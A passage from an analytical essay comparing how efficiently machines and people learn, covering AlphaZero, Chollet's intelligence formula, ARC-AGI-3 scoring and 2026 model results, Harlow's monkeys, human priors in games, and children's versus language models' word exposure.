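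The researchers then trained QUEEN in seven rounds with a method modelled on AlphaZero's. In each round, QUEEN explained a position and the positions that would follow three promising moves. Another language model combined these into a better explanation of the original position, and QUEEN learned from it. Stockfish was used to check the moves, whereas AlphaZero's training uses game results for this purpose. QUEEN's rating rose to 2697 after the seventh round.

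It's hard to say how quickly QUEEN learned chess. Leela had already learned from self-play, GPT-5.6-Sol had written QUEEN's first examples, and Stockfish corrected QUEEN's mistakes. Counting only the seven rounds would leave out most of the learning that produced its skill.

### Hours, games and positions

AlphaZero's learning is easier to measure, because it started with random weights and because Silver and colleagues published the main figures. It played 44 million games in nine hours of chess training and overtook Stockfish after four hours. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips (TPUs) to play the games and another 64 to train the network.

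Lifetime totals for grandmasters are harder to establish. The masters in the Buenos Aires study reported between about 3,000 and 24,000 hours of practice, and the record for rated games is 5,316. For illustration, the comparison below uses assumed totals for a grandmaster of 20,000 hours spent on chess and 50,000 games, including casual and online ones.

| Unit of experience | AlphaZero | Grandmaster (assumed) | Who needed less |
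|---|---|---|---|
| Hours by the clock | 9 | 20,000 | AlphaZero, by a factor of about 2,200 |
| Hours added up over all chips, or one brain | 45,600 | 20,000 | Grandmaster, by a factor of about 2 |
| Games played | 44 million | 50,000 | Grandmaster, by a factor of about 900 |
| Positions examined (rough estimate) | 3 trillion | 140 million | Grandmaster, by a factor of about 20,000 |

The last row assumes that AlphaZero's games lasted 90 moves, counting both sides, with 800 simulations per move, and that the grandmaster examined two positions a second for all 20,000 hours. The second row is the least meaningful, because a chip and a brain are so different that an hour of one is hardly comparable to an hour of the other.

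AlphaZero learned chess in far less time than any person, but it learned much less from each game. It finished training in nine hours because its chips played about 1,400 games every second. A person who played one game a minute without ever stopping would need 84 years to play as many games as AlphaZero played in training.

The assumptions would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion that AlphaZero needed more games than the grandmaster. If the grandmaster had played or studied 500,000 games, AlphaZero would still have needed 88 times as many. AlphaZero also became much stronger than a grandmaster, so its full training overstates the number of games it needed to reach that level. But even if it reached grandmaster strength after 1% of its games, that would be 440,000 games, almost nine times the grandmaster's assumed total. The grandmaster had other advantages, including earlier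 learning in childhood and books about centuries of chess.

Whether hours or games are the better measure of training depends on the purpose. A company that needs a strong chess program by tomorrow cares about hours, and perhaps the cost of the chips. The number of games matters more when each trial is slow or expensive. If AlphaZero had played its training games against people, one at a time and at an hour each, training would have taken about 5,000 years. It learned quickly because a computer can simulate chess perfectly and run thousands of games at once.

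### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess programs are now so strong that people learn from them. In *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, Jacobs puts Stockfish's rating at about 3653, nearly 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. Grandmasters prepare with these programs and often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, though remembering a program's moves is different from understanding the ideas behind them.

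In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of those ideas and teach them to people. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for a simple direction that was more strongly present throughout the preferred line.

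The researchers discarded about 98% of the directions they found. They kept a concept only if it was teachable and fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and then tested this student on new ones. The student learned the remaining concepts quickly, reaching a level on the test positions that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of ordinary self-play. How efficiently the same network learns therefore depends heavily on the examples it trains on.

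Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human experiment. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried to solve the puzzles on their own. Next, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

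| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before the teaching and 47% afterwards. One concept involved improving a piece's position with a quiet move that prepared an unusual sacrifice much later. In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose a natural developing move with the bishop. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop two squares further, provoking a pawn move that weakened Black's king and made it possible to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the next four.

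The evidence that the scores improved is fairly good, but weaker than the published statistics suggest. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Any whole-number changes that fit this pattern and total 11 puzzles have a standard error of at least 0.32 across the 13 concepts. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than seven.

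It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. No comparison group studied other AlphaZero positions, although the researchers had included such a comparison for the student network. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas. Teaching a second group of grandmasters with randomly chosen AlphaZero positions would help to test this explanation.

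If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they did so from only four examples of each, while the student network went through its examples 50 times. But the grandmasters already had decades of chess knowledge to help them interpret the examples, so the result can't show how much of their speed came from learning ability.

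## Measuring learning when knowledge and experience differ

Comparing the grandmasters with the student network is difficult because the grandmasters already knew so much chess. The same problem arises whenever one learner starts with more knowledge or gets more practice than another. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed a way to correct for both in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency.

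Chollet argues that skill at any single task, however hard, is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can give a machine as much skill as they like with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so he thinks a person who plays well must have learned to, using a general ability that could have served for other skills. The weak link between chess ratings and IQ suggests that inferring general ability from chess skill is unreliable even for people, and the inference fails for a machine whose builders supplied the skill.

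This also gives Chollet an answer to the common complaint that critics change the standard for intelligence whenever a computer masters something hard. He thinks the critics have a point. Researchers show intelligence when they create a chess program such as Deep Blue, and the program is a product of that intelligence.

### Chollet's formula

In words, a system's intelligence is how efficiently it gains skill across a range of tasks, allowing for what it knew beforehand, how much relevant experience it had and how far the tasks go beyond that experience. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

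I = average over tasks of [ w · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

The average covers the scope, the set of tasks the tester has chosen. For each task, w is its importance and θ is the level of skill the system has to reach. C is a curriculum, one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. Well-chosen examples can make learning much faster, as AlphaZero's student network showed, so the formula sums over many curricula to keep a lucky choice of lessons from deciding the result.

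The remaining terms are generalisation difficulty (GD), prior knowledge (P) and experience (E), and Chollet measures all three by the length of computer programs. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task at level θ, and H(S) its length in bits. H(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S given x as input. If x contains most of the solution, H(S | x) is small.

GD = H(S | S_train) / H(S)

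Here S_train is the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples. Suppose a system learns to recognise cows from photographs in which every cow stands on grass and no other animal does. The shortest successful rule may be "green background means cow". If the test photographs also show cows on grass, that rule is enough and GD is 0. If they show cows on beaches, the rule hardly helps and GD is close to 1.

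P = [H(S) − H(S | learner at the start)] / H(S)

P is the share of the solution that the learner has before the first trial, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it).

E = Σ [H(S | learner now) − H(S | learner now, new data)] / H(S)

This sum covers every step of training. E counts only information that is relevant to the task and that the learner doesn't currently have. Photographs of cars add nothing to E if the task is recognising cows, and neither does repeating a lesson the learner has fully absorbed. But if the learner forgets a lesson and needs it again, the lesson counts twice.

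Unlike ordinary learning efficiency, Chollet's measure also divides by prior knowledge (P), so the shogi expert C's head start would lower C's score. P can't be negative, so the formula has no separate term for misleading knowledge. A learner with a wrong idea of the task needs more experience and so looks less efficient.

### Equal skill, different scores

Suppose the shortest good solution to a task is 1,000 bits long and GD is 0.6. Systems X and Y both reach a skill level of 0.8. To keep the arithmetic simple, there is only one task, with a weight of 1, and one curriculum.

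| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Known at the start | 900 bits (P = 0.9) | 100 bits (P = 0.1) |
| Still to learn | 100 bits | 900 bits |
| Relevant information received | 900 bits (E = 0.9) | 1,100 bits (E = 1.1) |
| Score | 0.8 × 0.6 / 1.8 = 0.27 | 0.8 × 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.40 |

Y's score is 50% higher than X's, although X reached the same skill with less experience and would seem the quicker learner to a teacher who watched only the training. X received nine times as much information as it was missing, because it kept losing what it had been taught. Y received only 22% more than it was missing.

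The formula can also give the highest score to a system that learned nothing. If designers gave a system Z all 1,000 bits, it would need no training, so P would be 1, E would be 0 and the score would be 0.48, the best of the three. Chollet excludes such cases by holding that intelligence must involve learning and adapting, but the formula, read literally, allows them. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing tasks that nobody could have built into the system, as Chollet went on to do.

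### Objections to the definition

Nobody can calculate this score for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Compressing a known solution gives only an upper limit on the shortest program's length. The lengths also depend on the programming language, which can make a large difference when solutions are short. Chollet dismisses dictionary definitions of intelligence partly because nobody can measure anything with them, and his own score is open to a similar objection.

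A defender can fairly reply that a definition may guide the design of a test without appearing in the calculation. Testers can use tasks that require little prior knowledge, give everyone the same examples and then compare results. But the results then depend on how well those arrangements stand in for P, E and GD, which can't be determined from the formula.

The choice of scope matters more, because it can decide which system ranks higher. Suppose one system scores 0.4 on grid puzzles and 0.1 on languages, while another scores 0.2 and 0.3. With equal weights, both average 0.25, but the first ranks higher if puzzles get slightly more weight and lower if languages do. Setting the weights therefore means answering Thorndike's question to Smith, "To learn what?"

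Chollet accepts this. He regards intelligence as always relative to a scope, and he chooses the tasks that people can learn as his scope because his aim is human-like AI. He doesn't think people are universal learners. They are good at finding a short route through points on a map, for example, but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one. A score based on human tasks is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes it for a measure of learning in general.

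One can also doubt that intelligence is only efficiency. Under Chollet's definition, the old engineer who hasn't learned a method in ten years and Drexler's expert with amnesia would both get little credit for intelligence. The definition leaves out competence, except as a level that the learner has to reach. This is the opposite of the gap in the definitions Drexler criticised. Chollet would answer that skill is a product of intelligence and can be measured separately, which in effect reserves the word "intelligence" for learning ability. A company hiring an engineer to check a bridge next week would still want to know how competent the engineer is.

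The formula also omits efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk, which Chollet discusses but keeps out of the main definition. A system that took a century to learn everything it could from one example would still get an excellent score.

### From grid puzzles to games

Chollet published a test along with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, no larger than 30 by 30 cells. The player must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Everyone gets the same few examples, which holds experience constant. To limit the role of prior knowledge, the puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects hold together.

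Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions on these tests. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winning program in 2020 solved about 20% of the first test's private puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of handwritten operations. By 2024 the best competition score was 53.5%, from systems that continued training during the test. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning, so people took about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. Its best competition score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

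ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In one game, a key rotates a container and another pours paint, and the player has to work out that the aim is to copy a small picture shown in the corner.

Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic moves, while later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. A player who learned little on the early levels will therefore struggle later. Luck helps very little, since the designers wanted random play to succeed on a level at most once in 10,000 tries, except on some opening levels. Of the 135 games, 110 are private.

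### How ARC-AGI-3 is scored

The foundation counts the actions a player takes the first time they play a game and compares that count with a human baseline. Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the foundation ranked the people who finished it by the number of actions they took, and used the middle person's count as the baseline. If four or five people finished, the baseline was the third-lowest count.

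The score for a level is:

score = [min(1.15, h / a)]²

Here h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI system took. If h is 10, a system that takes 10 actions earns 100%, one that takes 20 earns 25%, and one that takes 50 earns 4%. Because the ratio is squared, a system that tries everything earns little credit. Official runs stop once a system has used five times the baseline number of actions, so 4% is the lowest score for a completed level.

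The cap of 1.15 limits the reward for beating people, so that one accidental shortcut can't dominate the results. The paper's text gives the maximum score for a level as 115%, although squaring 1.15 gives about 132%. A more important limit is that a system's score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed, however efficient it is.

Later levels have more weight in a game's score: in a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and a system takes 10, 20, 12 and 40 actions on the first four and fails the last. Its level scores are 100%, 25%, 69%, 6% and 0%, and its score for the game is about 26%. The final result is the average of the scores for all the games.

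The rules were slightly different when the test came out. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a baseline set by the second-best of ten players, with no credit for beating it. All four leading models scored below 1% at launch under both sets of rules.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person might fail quite a few of them, because it considered a game for inclusion if at least two of the ten players completed every level. The baseline leaves out people who didn't finish, so an AI system has to match a typical successful player to earn full marks.

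### What the action count leaves out

ARC-AGI-3 counts only the moves that a system submits to the game, so the system can reason for an hour, write programs or reconsider a plan fifty times without lowering its score. The foundation has good reasons for this choice. Actions are easier to compare between people and machines than thinking time is, and actions are what cost money or cause damage in the real world. But this scoring also lets a system make up for slow learning with extra thought.

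ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model's score rose steadily as testers allowed it more reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |

The model and the games stayed the same, so neither prior knowledge nor task difficulty can explain the rise. With more thought, Astra needed fewer actions, which made the whole run shorter and therefore cheaper. Even the cheapest of these runs cost about $475 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human players roughly $20 a game. Astra would score much worse if the score included the cost of thinking.

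An action count also mixes learning with carrying out what one has learned. Suppose someone who already knew a level could finish it in 8 moves, the human baseline is 10 moves, and an AI system takes 12. The system's score is 69%. But the person spent 2 moves finding out how the level works and the system spent 4, so by that measure the system was half as efficient. If the shortest solution were 2 moves instead of 8, the same totals would mean 8 exploratory moves for the person and 10 for the system, a much smaller gap. The foundation has estimates of the shortest solutions and could use them to separate learning from execution, but it doesn't do so in its score.

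The human baseline may also be too easy for machines to match, because players had little reason to limit their actions. They received $5 for each game they solved, regardless of how many actions they took, and pressing a key to see what it does is often quicker than working it out. Some players did restart levels they had already figured out to finish them more efficiently, but a group paid to use fewer actions might have set a harder target.

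### From under 1% to 81%

ARC Prize compares models in a standard setup with the same prompt for every model. A model can carry notes from one action to the next, but it loses the rest of its reasoning.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score in the standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| March | Four leading models | Under 1% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
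| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The July scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the December score from Faisal's report on the competition results. Both companies progressed very quickly. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about three months before GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 0.43%, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

It is hard to tell from the percentages how well a model plays. A model that completed every level but used 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%. One that matched people on the first four levels of five but failed the last would score nearly the same, 67%. A model that matched people on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score 6.7%, so GPT-5.6 Sol could have scored its 7.8% by doing little more than that.

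An analysis of 160 earlier runs helps to explain why scores were so low in the spring. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotated the container by its fourth move in the painting game, and the key that poured the paint by its sixth. But it never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring. Prior knowledge can evidently slow a learner down as well as speed it up. The models kept mistaking new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and GPT-5.5 wasted its moves in one game by treating it as Breakout, in which a player knocks out bricks with a ball.

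Astra was much better at combining what it noticed. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the position and planning moves. It used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

The 96% figure can't describe every level of the run that scored 62.7%. A system that beat the baseline on 96% of all levels would score above 90%, even if it failed only final levels, which carry the most weight. The figure is consistent with a run in which Astra kept its reasoning between moves and scored 99.9%, or it may cover only levels that the model finished. ARC Prize also revised five metrics after the launch, according to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), so accounts from different dates may not agree.

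Even with these uncertainties, the human advantage on this test has shrunk greatly. In March, no leading model could play some games that people learned in minutes. By September, a model could finish most levels of such games in fewer actions than a typical successful person, at least in a favourable setup. If the games were really new to the model, it learned them from less experience than people needed.

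### Training on similar games

The action count does not distinguish a fast learner from a player who already knows this kind of game. A system that recognises the mechanics at once needs no exploration, so it earns the same score as one that works them out very quickly. Training on similar games would raise P in Chollet's formula and lower the result, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 it only raises the result.

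The foundation believes this happened with its earlier tests. A developer can ask a model to invent thousands of ARC-like puzzles, have it solve them, check the answers automatically, train it on the successful reasoning and repeat. After millions of puzzles, few of the hidden test puzzles would be very different from anything in the training data. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 on a puzzle in which numbers stood for colours. The model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or explain the code. Its training data must therefore have included ARC material, but this doesn't show how much that material contributed to its score.

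For ARC-AGI-3, the designers kept most of the games private and made the private ones different from the 25 public examples. They also tried to make the games differ from one another, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. This test is partly based on Chollet's idea of measuring tasks by program length, but it is lenient. For example, if two games have 100-line solutions that share 80 lines, one program for both would need 120 lines instead of 200. That is only 40% shorter, so the pair would pass.

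People can also add prior knowledge through the harness. A team at Duke University built one while working with a few of the public games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it, but on another game it scored 0% either way. The official leaderboard excludes harnesses designed for the test, but the public competition lets teams build systems for it. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the competition's ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. The runner-up was 1.40 points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. A year earlier, the winner of a small trial competition had scored 12.58%. Some of that improvement must come from what the teams learned about the test.

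The suspicion about general-purpose models centres on Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, up from 1.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format had become public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles without seeing the private games. Anthropic has not explained the gain. The timing alone is weak evidence, especially since the ARC Prize Foundation had already released three trial games in July 2025. The foundation attributes the result to better logical reasoning.

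Opus 5 led Fable-class models by about ten points on ARC-AGI-3. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it scored 43.4, statistically level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. This is some independent evidence that Opus 5 had not simply become much better at learning new games, because its lead should then have carried over to Witness.

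In one Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. It can't have learned them by playing, so it must have already known them or guessed them from how the game looked. In another puzzle, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Similarly, chess masters remember real positions far better than scrambled ones.

Ning reasonably thinks the results fit training on this genre of game. But two puzzles are a very small sample, and a model can do badly on one by chance. The two benchmarks also use different games and scores, so a smaller gain on Witness doesn't show how much of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from special training. The Witness results also don't show what data Anthropic used. Familiarity with puzzle games probably helped Opus 5, but the evidence doesn't show that it accounts for most of the gain.

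Training on similar games could also have improved the model's ability to learn. Someone who has played hundreds of puzzle games knows to test each key once, watch for what changes and look for a target picture. Those habits would help even in a game with new rules. To find out whether a model had acquired such habits or only a stock of familiar rules, testers would need games that reward careful exploration but share no mechanics with earlier ones. They would also have to keep replacing these games, because developers can use each new test to decide what to train on next.

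### Testing for new ideas

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it is meant to test what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. The organisers think AI systems can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally, and cite this year's proofs on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis.

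ARC-AGI-3 does not measure invention. A player who works out that a key pours paint has discovered something new to them, but the designer put it there to be found. A test of invention would have to reward ideas the designer had not planned for, and judges would have to decide whether those ideas were good. They would also need to know whether a system had come up with an idea itself or had seen it in training. That is harder to check than whether a game is new, because an old idea can appear in a form that nobody recognises.

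## What counts as earlier experience

A tester who keeps a game secret still can't control what the players did before they saw it, so some of what looks like learning ability may itself have been learned.

### Monkeys that learned to learn

The psychologist Harry Harlow demonstrated this with monkeys in 1949. In each problem, a monkey could look under one of two objects for food, which was always under the same object. After several trials, Harlow replaced both objects and started a new problem. He gave the monkeys 344 problems in all. According to Medin (1972), this was the first experiment designed specifically to study how monkeys' learning carries over from one problem to another.

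The monkeys had to guess on the first trial of every problem, because the earlier problems gave no clue to which new object hid the food. On the early problems, they improved gradually from trial to trial. By the end, they chose correctly on well over 90% of second trials. They had learned to stay with the first object if it hid food and to switch if it didn't. Harlow called this a learning set.

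By the last problem, the monkeys had been through at least 2,000 earlier trials, even if each problem had only six. An observer who saw only that problem would think that monkeys can learn from a single trial.

Age matters as well as practice. *Performance of infant rhesus monkeys on discrimination learning, delayed response* (Harlow, Harlow and colleagues, 1960) compared monkeys between 60 and 360 days old. The ability to learn a first problem increased until about 150 days and then levelled off. But at every age tested, the young monkeys were worse than adults at forming learning sets, and the youngest hardly formed any. A young monkey can therefore be good at learning one problem before it is good at learning from a series of them.

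### A video game without familiar cues

People bring much more to a new task than a rule for choosing between two objects. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this prior knowledge helps by removing familiar cues from a game. Players used the arrow keys to move a figure across platforms and up ladders. Nobody told them that they had to avoid spikes and a pink enemy, pick up a key and reach a door.

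The researchers made several versions with the same layout and the same shortest route, and recruited 120 people online for each. The table shows the average results.

| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
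| Misleading objects, such as coins in place of the enemy | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured empty space, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| None of the visual cues to objects | 20 | 40 |

Knowing that keys open doors helped players. Nearly everyone fetched the key first in the original game, but only 42 of 120 players reached it before the door when both were plain blocks. More general expectations mattered even more, such as the assumption that anything that stands out is worth investigating, which the decoys made useless.

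Without any visual cues to objects, people took 11 times as long as in the original game. The true effect may be larger, because many players gave up, and the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another simple game, 30 people headed straight for a princess, and reaching her ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it happened to find prizes hidden in the empty space.

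To compare people with machines, Dubey and colleagues used a smaller game, which people finished in about 3,000 actions, or about 6,500 when the textures were unfamiliar. A reinforcement learning program that began with no knowledge of the world needed about 4 million actions for either version. Changing the textures therefore reduced the human advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. If people had slowed down 11-fold, as they did in the larger game, the program would still have needed about 120 times as many actions as they did.

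The remaining gap doesn't measure learning ability alone, because the players still knew about gravity and arrow keys and knew that games have goals. The program also started with some built-in structure. It needed almost twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, which Dubey and colleagues attribute to its convolutional network, a design that responds to a visual pattern in the same way wherever it appears on the screen.

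### Inheritance, upbringing and training

A full account of earlier experience would include everything that shaped a learner. A language model does most of its learning in pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, in which it learns to predict text. The table shows one way to match a model's history with a person's.

| Stage | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | Evolution of the brain | Choice of architecture and training method |
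| Broad early learning | Childhood | Pretraining |
| Instruction | Schooling | Later training on good answers, feedback and problems |
| The new task | Lessons and practice | Examples in the model's input, or further training |

Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, restate Chollet's definition in a way that covers all these stages. Their version counts built-in structural advantages against a learner, as well as knowledge and experience. By this standard, evolved brain structure that helps a person recognise objects counts against that person, as a convolutional design counts against a program.

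The boundaries between the stages are uncertain. Two-month-old infants already expect an object to move as one connected whole, and they may have inherited this expectation or learned it since birth. In machine learning, researchers try many network designs before they find a good one. The successful network contains no record of the failures, but its design reflects what the researchers learned from them. This process resembles evolution, except that people do the selecting.

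### Words heard and words read

Words are the easiest unit for comparing children with language models. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that children hear between 100,000 and 1 million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by the age of three. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, give a figure of about 50 million words by the age of five.

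Estimates for older children vary more. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) puts the total by age 13 at 100 million to 1 billion. The top of that range looks too high, because *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites only about 350 million by college age.

Language models are trained on far more words than children hear. DeepMind trained its 2022 model Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion words. That is more than 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard, according to BabyLM, an annual competition to train language models on human-scale amounts of text. Frank notes that developers now routinely train even open-source models on trillions of words. A model trained on 10 trillion words would have received 100,000 words for each of a child's 100 million.

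These ratios measure how much models read, which may be more than they need for a particular skill. BLiMP, a common test of grammar, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The scores below come from Bazin and colleagues, except Pythia's, which comes from *Reading Without a Reader* (2026).

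| Learner | Words in the training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Pythia-410m | About 230 billion | 80.5% |
| Individual adults | (Hundreds of millions heard or read) | About 90% |

GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 BabyLM competition, matched Pythia using about 1/23,000 as much text. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-BERT, because the competition set no limit that year on how many times a model could train on the same text, and a third of the text came from a collection written by a larger language model. GPT-BERT was also trained to fill gaps using the words on both sides, which seems to help on this test. Even so, a network can evidently learn a good deal of grammar from fewer words than a five-year-old has heard.

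Small models do much worse on some rarer constructions. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on 10 million to 50 million words hardly beat chance at forming questions correctly. These constructions matter because the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the speech children hear fits many possible grammars, so children must be born with constraints that rule most of them out. This argument would be much weaker if ordinary networks could learn such constructions from the same amount of language. So far they have not, but Bazin and colleagues add that this failure doesn't prove Chomsky right.

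The 2026 competition limits rereading as well as the amount of text. In its smallest track, a model may use 10 million words of text and read 100 million in total, counting repeats. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading entries from the public leaderboard on 8 September. The entries scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, but 36% to 41% on a test of physical common sense, where random guessing would score 37.5%. The overall leader came from Qiushi Engine, an AI research system at Zhejiang University that developed and tested its own training methods.

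More text helps, but models still learn less about the world than about grammar. In the 100-million-word track, *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score at the time of writing was 80.75%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a leading score of only 59.54% on a test of elementary world knowledge, where guessing would give 50%. Similarly, in *Baby Scale* (2026), models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard improved acceptably on grammar with more data, but improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text.

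Children also learn about the world by watching, touching and asking questions. Counting only words leaves this out, so children look more efficient than they are. But sight can't explain the whole gap, because children born blind also learn language well.

The count for the models is incomplete too. BabyLM now lets entrants use feedback from a larger teacher model, which may have read trillions of words that don't count towards the student's limit. The research that went into a winning design doesn't count either. Chess networks that play without search raise the same problem when they learn from moves that Stockfish has scored.

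### Children who speed up

Children learn later words from fewer examples, much as Harlow's monkeys learned later problems from fewer trials. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo. Frank measured this change using parents' reports of which words 1,841 children aged eight months to three years could say.

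In Frank's model, a child's odds of saying a given word grow in proportion to age^κ. If κ were 1, a child would gain the same amount from each new example, and the odds would double whenever the child's age doubled. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across five datasets. At 10.6, doubling the child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. The corresponding exponent for GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children was around 1, so their learning did not speed up.

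The children may have learned how to learn, for example by using familiar words and grammar to work out what a new word means. Their memory, processing speed and speech were also developing. A child may understand a word for months before being able to pronounce it, and these reports cover only words that children say. Like Harlow's study of infant monkeys, the data can't fully separate practice from maturation.

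Language models may need much more text than a child hears before they start to learn quickly from new examples. They can do this by in-context learning, which means improving within one session from material in their input while their weights stay fixed. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the parts of a network required for this develop only after it has read 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This is about 2 to 4 billion words, or 20 to 40 times what a 13-year-old has heard, if a child hears 100 million words by that age. Much of a language model's ability to learn from examples therefore comes from its pretraining, as the monkeys' learning sets came from their earlier problems.

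### Two hours of Atari

Video games allow a comparison with programs that have had no pretraining. In 2016 Brenden Lake and colleagues used Atari games to argue that machines learned far too slowly. DeepMind's program DQN had played each game for about 924 hours, while the human player it was compared with had practised for about two.

The gap in playing time has since closed on many games. The Atari 100k benchmark lets a program take 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. According to *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), the human player had the same amount of time to get to know a game. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is average human performance. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) report that their program scored 0.96 and BBF, the earlier program they built on, scored 0.84 under the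 same settings.

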